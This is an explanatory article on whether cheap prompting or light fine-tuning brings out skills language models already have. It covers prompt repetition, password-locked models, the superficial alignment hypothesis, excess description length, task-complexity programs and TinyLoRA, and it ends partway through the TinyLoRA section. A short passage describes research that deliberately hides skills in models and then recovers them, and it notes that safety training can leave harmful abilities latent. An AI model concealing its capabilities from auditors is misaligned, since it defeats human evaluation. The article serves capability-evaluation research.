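# Can cheap post-training unlock capabilities a model already has?

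## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it does not show?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, then software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. How well the model does arithmetic, translates or writes code depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training sets. It also depends, sometimes surprisingly strongly, on how the user words the request. A latent capability is a skill that a model does not show under ordinary prompting but does show after a small intervention that does not itself supply the skill. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has, while teaching means training that gives the model a capability it lacked.

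In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) give an unusually clean example of a capability that a model has but does not show. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, a prompt that listed 50 names and then asked which was 25th. It answered correctly 21.33% of the time. When they repeated the whole prompt, list and question together, accuracy rose to 97.33%. They had not changed the model's parameters, and the second copy of the prompt added no new information.

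The researchers attribute the gain to the order in which the model reads the prompt. Most language models process text from left to right, and no token can draw on the tokens after it. With one copy of the prompt, the model therefore processes all 50 names before it reaches the question. In the doubled prompt, every name in the second list comes after a complete copy of the question. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so length alone does not explain the gain.

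The researchers designed the list of names to show what repetition can do, so it favors the method. They also tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, across a range of benchmark settings. Of the 70 pairings of model and setting, repetition improved results by a statistically significant amount in 47 and significantly worsened them in none. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, presumably because such reasoning often starts by restating the request.

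Adding one line to the end of the prompt had a similar effect on Claude 2.1, a 2023 Anthropic model that could take in about 500 pages but often failed to answer questions that depended on a single sentence deep inside them. Willison (2023), in *6th December 2023*, quotes the line: "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* reports that the line raised the score on the company's own retrieval test from 27% to 98%.

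### Where a model's skills come from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, and its parameters come to hold whatever grammar, facts and methods help with that prediction. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given one exam question, it may well write three more instead of answering it. Post-training is everything developers do to the parameters after pretraining.

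Prompting changes the model's input but not its parameters. The user might add an instruction, a few solved examples or a request to work step by step.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers, called demonstrations, and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from human preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from an automatic check, such as comparing the final number with an answer key.

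Either kind of training can adjust all of a model's parameters, or it can leave them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added parameters that changes the model's behaviour. LoRA adapters, the usual kind, amount to less than 1% of a model's parameters, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026).

### Showing a skill and having it

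In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) planned to hide skills in models deliberately, so they needed a working definition of a capability. They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task, and possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. For example, a prompt that tests whether a model can translate single words from French to English may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French-English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the translations. By this standard, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite possessed the ability to find the 25th name all along.

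The definition makes it very hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because a model that fails under a thousand prompts might succeed under the next one. For the same reason, Greenblatt and colleagues define a hidden capability relative to a person. A capability is hidden from an auditor if some prompt brings it out but the auditor does not know that prompt, though it may not be hidden from somebody else.

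They also count a model as having a skill only if prompts can bring it out, knowingly excluding skills that easy fine-tuning would elicit. Latent capability is a broader notion that allows light training, so the rule against dictionaries has to cover training examples too. Ten thousand pairs of French and English words are plainly a dictionary. But if a model trained on only ten pairs correctly translates other words, it must have learned those words earlier.

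*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a second account, from philosophy, that starts from how people ascribe abilities to each other. Its running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Neither a failure nor a success settles whether he can. He might have the skill but fail because the room is badly lit. He might also succeed without the skill, because he had memorised these particular vases, or because the forgeries happened to be shabbier and he was sorting by condition.

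Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries". The background conditions include the prompt and the way software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, so no inner effort is involved. They suggest a behavioural test for this, in which the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to X and stay the same when the tester changes something that does not.

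If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If an instruction before the original question tells the model to output 57 whatever it is asked, the model still gives the right answer, but it would presumably also give 57 after the swap, so it is not adding. The tester discards such outputs and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest. If very few outputs remain, the conclusion about whether the model can add deserves little trust.

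This test makes the word "reasonable", which Greenblatt and colleagues leave to judgement, somewhat more precise. Suppose the tester falsifies one entry in the dictionary prompt but leaves the question unchanged. A model that really translates should keep its answer, while a model that looks the word up should copy the error. However, Harding and Sharadin name translation as a skill for which nearly any change to the input may matter to the task. They also accept that behaviour alone cannot always settle which explanation is best, so one would sometimes have to look inside the model.

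Their distinction also helps separate the effects of different interventions. Solved examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task. A request for step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. When developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make a model harmless, the training mostly lowers how often the model attempts harmful tasks. Harding and Sharadin think it leaves the underlying ability in place for most skills.

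### Why "already has" needs a limit

With enough training, almost any model can do almost anything, a difficulty that prompting mostly avoids. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original. They see no difference in kind between tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old one's parameters. In the extreme case, the starting parameters are random, and full pretraining and post-training produce a model that translates French. Nobody would say that the random parameters could already translate French, yet they pass any test that requires only that some amount of training leads to success.

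So the claim that a model "already has" a skill is incomplete without a limit on how much may be added. Harding and Sharadin treat having a capability as a matter of degree. If a model succeeds after fine-tuning that used very little computation relative to its original training, that is indirect evidence that it had the ability before, and the amount of computation might serve as a measure of how hard the ability is to elicit. The evidence is only indirect because a small addition can also teach a model something new, as when one sentence tells it who won last week's election. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for a principled budget and score that would together count as "superficial", and concluded that no such cut-off seems to exist. They report the trade-off between the two instead.

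There is a further ambiguity in the budget, because "cheap" has at least four meanings in this literature.

- Examples: how many demonstrations or practice problems the training uses. A thousand is few next to instruction datasets that run into the millions.
- Changed parameters: how much of the model the training touches. This is the sense in which a LoRA adapter is cheap.
- Bits of information: how long a program has to be to adapt the model, counting any data, adapter or prompt that the program carries. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, sufficed for strong performance on some of their tasks.
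- Compute or money: what the computation and the human labour cost.

The same method can rank low on one of these measures and high on another. Training on a handful of examples may still alter every parameter. Reinforcement learning can work with a few thousand problems, but it may need a lot of compute because the model makes many attempts at each. The measure in bits counts only the finished program, not the search that found it, so a one-line prompt counts as very few bits even if a team took a month to discover it.

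Which meaning of "cheap" matters depends on the question. Counting examples or bits is most useful for finding out whether the skill was there beforehand, because a small number of either limits what the training could have added. Money matters more for judging the risk that a stranger will unlock a dangerous skill.

### What counts as a new setting

The deployment context is the setting in which people use a model: the format, subject, tools, task length and standard of success. Any of these can be unfamiliar to the model, and four cases need separate treatment because cheap post-training does something different in each.

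In the simplest case, a model gives the right answer in a format that the scoring program does not read. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On one science question, the base model ended by saying that the correct answer was B, while the trained model put B inside a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematical text. Both were right, but a scoring program that reads only the box marked the base model wrong. Over 500 such questions, training raised the score by 30.6 percentage points under this program, but by only 9.8 under a program that accepts either form. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from the change in format. In one pair with 32 billion parameters, trained by another recipe, format accounted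 for almost none of the gain.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter base model Llama-3, one on 1,000 varied examples of good assistant answers and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On a test of similar mathematics problems, the first scored 14.7% and the second 46.5%. The subject of the examples clearly mattered, since both copies were trained on the same number. We cannot tell from these two scores whether the extra 32 points reflect ability the model already had or ability it gained from the mathematics training.

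The answer is clearer for new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues also collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the model's knowledge ended. The base model correctly answered 8% of direct questions about them. Rewording a question can't elicit a fact the model never saw, so someone has to supply it, in the prompt or through training. But using the fact is a separate skill. In one question, they ask for the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. To answer, the model needs a new fact (the artist was Miley Cyrus), an old one (her father is Billy Ray Cyrus) and the ability to join them. A correct answer can therefore depend on both teaching and elicitation.

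Long work with tools is the hardest of the four to assess. Here a scaffold, the software around the model, lets it search, run code, keep notes and take repeated turns. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to test its skills does not help estimate what tools and scaffolds would add. Length adds to the difficulty, because a model may have every skill a long task requires and still fail it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no way to correct them, completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

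### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The question of what post-training adds became prominent in 2023, when *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named one possible answer the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning the adaptation of a model to users' wishes, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in conversation. In other words, the base model can already produce many kinds of text, including helpful answers, and post-training teaches it which kind people want. *LIMA* drew the testable corollary that a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

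To test it, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Most of these examples came from online forums such as Stack Exchange, filtered for quality, and the researchers wrote 200 by hand. Human judges compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

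The result attracted attention because a thousand examples had been enough to make a respectable assistant, while other developers were training on millions of examples and human judgements. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* took up the result and argued that a base model could do well with examples in the prompt and no tuning at all. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* also supports the broader idea, likening a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race, and post-training to the aerodynamic work that makes the car much faster over the season. Yet the same essay calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, arguing that a few thousand examples change a model's style and its scores on a narrow set of tests, but that post-training on other data can do far more.

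The weakness in the original evidence is how answers were judged. Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to compare their two Llama-3 versions' answers to the school mathematics problems. It preferred the version trained on general assistant answers 84.4% of the time, although that version solved fewer than a third as many problems as the other. A judge can evidently favor an answer's style over its correctness. Zhou and colleagues relied largely on such preferences, so their result is good evidence that a thousand examples can teach a model how to answer, but much weaker evidence about what it can work out.

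Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best, because scores in mathematics kept rising with more examples. This does not quite refute it, because, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues object, the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Without those definitions, one person can see a model's score climb slowly over thousands of examples and conclude that the skill was missing, while another sees a tiny adapter bring the same model to a high score and concludes that the skill was there.

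## How can bringing out an old skill be told apart from teaching a new one?

Suppose two models each solve 5% of a set of multiplication problems. One can already multiply but doesn't recognise the notation, while the other has never learned to multiply. After a developer fine-tunes both on the same thousand examples, each solves 90%. Their scores match both before and after training, so the scores can't show which model already had the skill. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* and argue that other common measures, such as the number of examples a model needs, don't cleanly separate the two cases either.

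When a score keeps rising with more examples, it is still unclear whether training is teaching a new skill or bringing out an old one. The dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis is an example. Models fine-tuned on the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct 2 kept improving up to 14.3 million examples, but Interconnects replies that the vast majority of the gains came at the beginning of training.

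The number of examples needed to bring out a skill varies widely, even when the model certainly has it. Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills in models and then often needed only one demonstration to recover them on tasks with long answers, but a few hundred on a multiple-choice test. The amount of information in each answer may help explain the difference. A yes/no answer carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. A letter from A to D carries about two bits, while a page of worked solution can carry hundreds.

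### Gap recovered

The simplest measure of a cheap intervention compares its gain with the gain from full fine-tuning:

gap recovered = (score after the cheap intervention − untrained score) / (score after full fine-tuning − untrained score)

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning remains when researchers train only a tiny number of parameters. If a model scores 20% before fine-tuning, 80% after full fine-tuning and 65% with a small adapter, the adapter has achieved 45 of the 60 points gained by full fine-tuning, or 75%. This ratio puts tasks with very different scores on one scale.

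The ratio depends heavily on how well the full fine-tuning worked. If full fine-tuning had reached only 50% in the example, the same adapter would have recovered 150% of the gap. Full fine-tuning may also have taught the model part of the skill, in which case poor elicitation explains only part of the gap.

More seriously, the ratio doesn't account for what the intervention supplied. A prompt that contains the test answers would recover the whole gap or more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a less blatant case, in which a small model improves its answer by asking a stronger model ten yes/no questions. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, this recovered 23% to 72% of the gap between the small model and a large one.

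This gap is between two models rather than two stages of training, but the same warning applies. Even ten bits can single out one possibility among 1,024, and the small model receives ten new bits for every problem. Over a test of 1,000 problems it receives 10,000 bits, and it still has to ask again on the next one. So a large gain from a few bits per problem doesn't necessarily show that the model already had the skill. The relevant measure is how much information the model gains in training that then helps it with problems it has not seen.

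### Measuring what a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL) as a measure for telling the two apart. It is based on the loss, which training reduces. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss on that answer is −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half means a loss of 1 bit, one eighth means 3 bits, and certainty means 0.

The loss is also the length of the message needed to communicate the correct answer. If two people have the same model, and it assigns probability p to the correct answer, one can send the other that answer in about −log₂ p bits, because they can agree in advance to use shorter codes for answers the model rates as more probable.

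Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice has a set of training questions with their answers, while Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of the untrained model and agree on exactly how to train it. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on that answer, which keeps the copies identical, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the second answer. By the end, Bob has Alice's fine-tuned model, although she never sent him any parameters. The total length of her message is the sum of the model's losses on the examples, each measured just before the model trains on that example. This method is called prequential coding.

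Some of that message contains nothing the model could learn. If a question has several equally good answers, for instance, even a fully trained model can't predict which one the dataset will contain. The final model's average loss on new examples measures how much of this remains, and EDL subtracts it:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of training examples, and L is the final model's average loss on fresh test examples. Developers often train on the same examples several times before measuring L, but only the loss from the first exposure enters the sum, because Alice has to send each answer only once.

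Take two learners, each trained on eight examples, and each with a final test loss of 0.5 bits.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A, loss in bits | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Learner B, loss in bits | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 14.2 |

The part to subtract is 8 × 0.5 = 4 bits for both learners, so A has an EDL of 6.5 − 4 = 2.5 bits and B has 14.2 − 4 = 10.2 bits. Both began by giving the correct answer a probability of one eighth and ended by giving it about 71%. But A reached that level after one example, while B needed nearly all of them and absorbed four times as much information.

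A single example can bring out an old skill by showing the model which of its skills to use. Donoway and colleagues describe a model that could interpret a task in several ways and can already carry out each one. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" might call for "4" or for "A simple addition problem". If there are eight equally likely interpretations, and each predicts a different answer to the first example, then seeing that answer rules out seven of them and carries 3 bits of information.

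EDL also passes a basic check, because it is zero when training teaches the model nothing that helps on new examples. Suppose the n training answers are random picks from four labels, so each takes 2 bits to send. The model may memorise them all, but new labels will still take 2 bits each, so EDL is 2n − 2n = 0.

### The signatures of elicitation and teaching

A single EDL value is hard to interpret because 10 bits might be a lot for one task and very little for another. Repeating the training with datasets of different sizes and dividing each EDL by the number of examples tells us more. We can do this for the two learners if we assume that training stops after one pass, that the test loss at that point equals the loss listed for the next example, and that the test loss stays at 0.5 after the eighth example.

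| Training examples | Learner A, EDL per example | Learner B, EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Learner A's first example is the most valuable, and EDL per example falls from there, which is characteristic of elicitation. For learner B, EDL per example rises before it falls, as is typical of teaching.

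The rise may seem strange, because one might expect a model that knows nothing to learn most from its first few examples. Donoway and colleagues explain it with a task that consists of K separate concepts. One example is enough to learn a concept, and knowing the concept saves Δ bits on every later question about it. After five examples of a task with 100 concepts, the model can handle about 5% of new questions. Alice has sent five surprising answers, but nearly all new questions are just as surprising as before, so the subtraction removes most of what she sent. Only when the model has covered a good part of the task does the test loss fall far enough for the earlier examples to count. On average,

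EDL per example = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

This grows roughly in proportion to n at first, peaks when n is about 1.79 times K, and then declines. With 100 concepts, the peak is at about 179 examples. Real skills don't divide into equal, independent concepts, and the researchers offer the formula only as an illustration.

Elicitation and teaching should also differ in total EDL, which should be small relative to the improvement when the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues report that an adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning once the task requires it to absorb more than a certain number of bits per trainable parameter. This threshold is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. An adapter with a million parameters would thus reach its limit at 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and at more than a million bits for teaching.

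The teaching threshold makes sense as a limit on storage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so an adapter that has to hold more than 1 bit per parameter may be getting full. An adapter at 0.01 bits per parameter is nowhere near full, and it is unclear why it should fall behind. Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for the thresholds is an open question. For now the thresholds are a pattern in the data, and they are weaker evidence than the shape of the EDL curve for deciding whether training brought out an old skill or taught a new one.

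### Do the signatures track prior knowledge?

The evidence comes mainly from *Bits That Count*, a 2026 ICML paper that covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues preview results for models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families. Eliciting an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits of information in a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best score.

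Taken alone, such results could be circular. Nobody has a full list of what a model learned in pretraining, so a researcher who sees a falling curve and calls it elicitation hasn't tested that claim. The controlled experiments in *Bits That Count* avoid this problem by changing what the model knows beforehand. In one example, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model multiplication with problems in operator notation and then measured EDL on the target task. The task had previously shown the teaching signature, but now it showed the elicitation signature, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. In a separate check, they shuffled the answers among the questions, and EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn.

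This is good evidence that prior knowledge produces the elicitation signature, since the experimenters taught the models that knowledge themselves. It is less certain that the signature indicates prior knowledge when a skill's origin is unknown. A skill just taught in isolation is probably tidier than one picked up from scattered text during pretraining, and these models are small by 2026 standards.

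### What can distort EDL

EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model. Donoway and colleagues compare two training runs that differ only in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), which is ten times smaller in one run. The slower run stays at high losses for longer, so its losses add up to a larger total, even if both runs end at the same test loss. Learner B could therefore be the same model as learner A, trained with a learning rate too low to make full use of the first example. The researchers consider this dependence legitimate because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information, and they advise keeping the method fixed in comparisons. That helps, but the same setting may suit one model much better than another.

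The answer format can cause the opposite error. If every answer in the training set begins "The answer is", the model learns to predict those words within a few examples, and its loss drops. EDL per example may then fall early, as in elicitation, before the model has learned anything about the subject. With a small dataset, one might never see the later rise. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the answer tokens, or teaching the format separately beforehand. In Lyu's results on boxed answers, most of an apparent gain came from the format, which suggests that this precaution matters in practice.

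A lower loss does not always mean better answers. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 examples of written-out reasoning restored substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out examples improved. They had presumably become better at predicting the wording of such reasoning but not at reaching the right answer. EDL would include that improvement as absorbed information, at least if it were calculated over every token, so it should be paired with a measure of correct answers.

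EDL is also an average. If a rule saves 5 bits but applies to only 1% of inputs, it contributes about 0.05 bits per example to the expected improvement. A skill that matters only in rare situations therefore barely shows up in an average over a broad test. The analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has no fixed list of answers for Alice to send, and Donoway and colleagues leave that extension to later work.

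### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. Instead of recording what one training run puts into a model, they ask how little anyone would have to add to reach a given score. They define a task T by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For a target score d, the task complexity is

C(T at score d) = length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T

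and the version that matters most here is

C(T at score d, given the model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least d when it may also use the model's parameters

The second definition doesn't count the model toward the program's length. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would need to understand ordinary English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. If a short program is enough once the model is available, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. This inference only works if the program would have to be long without the model. Copying a sentence takes only a short program with or without a model, so the short program isn't evidence of what the model contains.

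In practice, the researchers wrote Python programs that adapt a model and measured the programs' sizes. Some programs contain a prompt with solved examples. Others contain an adapter, usually stored at 16 bits per parameter. The rest contain training examples and fine-tune the model when they run. These use nearly the same method as Alice and Bob, because the model itself compresses the examples before training on them. But such a program must also contain the questions, and its size includes the unpredictable part of the data, which EDL subtracts. Even if we count only the answers, learner A's program would contain 6.5 bits of data and learner B's 14.2, compared with EDLs of 2.5 and 10.2.

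This way of counting also shows why the number of changed parameters can badly overstate how much a model has learned. Full fine-tuning alters all 3 billion parameters of the smallest model in the study, but the mathematics training set is only about 30 million bits, or 3.75 megabytes. A program containing that data and a short script to repeat the training could reproduce the change, so the change cannot require more information than the data and script contain.

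The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 0.54 kilobytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Most of that length is the Python script, which takes 2,832 bits when the program stores training examples and 3,704 when it stores a prompt. That leaves fewer than 200 bytes for the compressed material about mathematics. This seems too little to teach a model arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability behind the 72.2% must have come from pretraining.

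Translation from English to French gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits, or 0.50 kilobytes, raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, an instruction-following test that checks whether a response obeys rules such as "use only lowercase", the models needed programs of about 1.25 megabytes or more to reach their best scores.

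The best method depended on how long the program was allowed to be. Prompts gave modest gains with the shortest programs, stored training examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters reached the highest scores with the longest programs.

### From the pretrained to the post-trained model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared the same models at different stages of training. With random parameters, Olmo 3 7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried. After pretraining, the best program brought it to 67.6%. Enough training could turn random parameters into almost any model, but limiting program length separates them quite sharply from a pretrained model.

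That separation weakens if the limit is too high. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up about 6 gigabytes, so a program of that length can hold an entire fine-tuned copy of the model. It could then run without using the original, and the score would be little evidence of what the original contained. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B reached its best results with far shorter programs, about 625 kilobytes on GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes on IFEval.

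After post-training, the required program length fell sharply. For both models, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training brings out what the models learned in pretraining, since they then need much less added information to reach a strong score.

The collapse fits that account, but it would fit teaching just as well, because a model that has thoroughly learned a new skill needs only a short program to use it. The researchers note that the post-training of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, and they ran translation and a test of logical inference as further checks. The amount of post-training matters too, and SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, roughly 150 gigabytes of text. The best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from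 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. If post-training had only made existing ability easier to reach, some long program should bring the pretrained SmolLM3 to similar scores, but the researchers found none. They may not have searched well enough, or post-training may have taught the model something.

### Why the measured lengths are only upper bounds

No procedure can calculate task complexity exactly in every case. Researchers can only find a program that works and conclude that the shortest one is no longer. A short program is therefore strong evidence that the model had most of the skill, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it did not, as with a series of failed prompts.

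The true values could be much lower. *Requential Coding* points out that prequential codes record the exact sequence of training data, however little the model learns from it, so they are long when the data is hard to predict. It proposes having a teacher model choose among samples the student model generates, so the code needs to record only those choices. The resulting codes are often orders of magnitude shorter. If something similar works for these tasks, some of the programs that store training examples are much longer than necessary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining stored examples with a few trained weights, but this did not improve on their earlier results, and they could not say whether those were already close to the minimum.

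Even with exact values, the line between elicitation and teaching would be a matter of judgement. About half a kilobyte brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, and 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. If the limit for elicitation is 1 megabyte, the ability behind the last six points counts as one the model already had, but if the limit is 1 kilobyte, this has not been shown. EDL has no natural threshold either, and on a task that mixes old skills with new facts, its curve can only indicate which kind of learning dominates.

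The measure leaves out the search for a short program, which can take a lot of data and computing power. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters for mathematics on 395,000 examples. Somebody without those examples, or without the computing power to train on them, might never find the program. Once one person has found it, though, anyone who has the model can use it by copying a small file.

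## How few examples or parameters are enough?

Researchers have improved models considerably by training a few dozen parameters, or by showing a model a few dozen worked solutions. These counts are easy to misread, because training only a few parameters may still take thousands of problems, and the size of the gain depends on how low the model scored beforehand.

### Parameters picked at random

The trained parameters can be chosen at random. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one by training only 10 to 100 such parameters. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

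Choosing the parameters at random matters because a search for the hundred most useful ones could itself have supplied information about the task. A random choice supplies none, so all the new information has to fit into the trained values. At 16 bits each, 100 values take up 200 bytes and 10,000 take up 20 kilobytes.

A logistic curve fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. Such a curve is S-shaped and flattens near its ceiling. To see what it implies, suppose that it runs over the logarithm of the number of parameters N, and that it passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. Then

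gap recovered = 1 / (1 + (100/N)^0.64)

| Trained parameters | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap recovered in this illustration | 19% | 50% | 81% | 95% | 99% |

The first hundred parameters contribute as much here as all the later ones together. The researchers found that the logistic relation held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families. They treat their counts as upper bounds, since a better method might need fewer parameters, but "up to half" describes the best cases.

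They explain the result with a simplified picture in which each trained parameter helps encode how to reach knowledge that the model already holds.

### Thirteen trained numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a redesigned adapter that can shrink to a single number. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of parameters, called matrices. TinyLoRA reduces the change to these matrices in four steps.

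1. Ordinary LoRA leaves a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices: W′ = W + AB. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. A can be a single column and B a single row, which together hold 8,192. The number of columns in A is the adapter's rank. Even at rank 1, an adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million numbers.
2. LoRA-XS, an earlier refinement, takes the thin matrices from W itself. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits W into input patterns V, output patterns U and strengths Σ. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest patterns and trains only a small r × r matrix R that recombines them: W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ. With r = 2, that leaves four numbers to train per matrix.
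3. TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of random matrices that never change: W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ. Training sets only the weights v₁ to vᵤ, and u can be 1.
4. Several matrices share the same weights. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 560 matrices to adapt, so one number for each would still make 560. If all of them share one weight, the whole adapter is a single number.

TinyLoRA can therefore only recombine the strongest patterns in each matrix. It has very little room for anything new.

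Morris and colleagues experimented on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that had already been through post-training. They report that reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised its score from 76% to 91% when they trained only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

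They then trained the same model on harder problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on six benchmarks. The table shows the scores on four of them and the average of all six. AIME24 and AMC23 come from American mathematics competitions.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average of six | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 | 0% |
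| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 100% |

Other models needed more. For the 3-billion-parameter version, training 16 numbers recovered 29% of the gap in the average score, and training 252 recovered 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the 7B model's mathematics version, recovered 29% with 196 numbers and 70% with 392. So how many numbers a model needs depends on its earlier training as well as its size.

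### Two starting scores for one model

The 15-point gain on GSM8K is less certain than it looks, because the paper gives two scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training. It reports 76% where it describes the GSM8K runs, but 88.2% in the table of harder benchmarks. Morris and colleagues took the second figure from an earlier project, SimpleRL. Measured from that higher score, the gain from training 13 parameters is 3.6 points.

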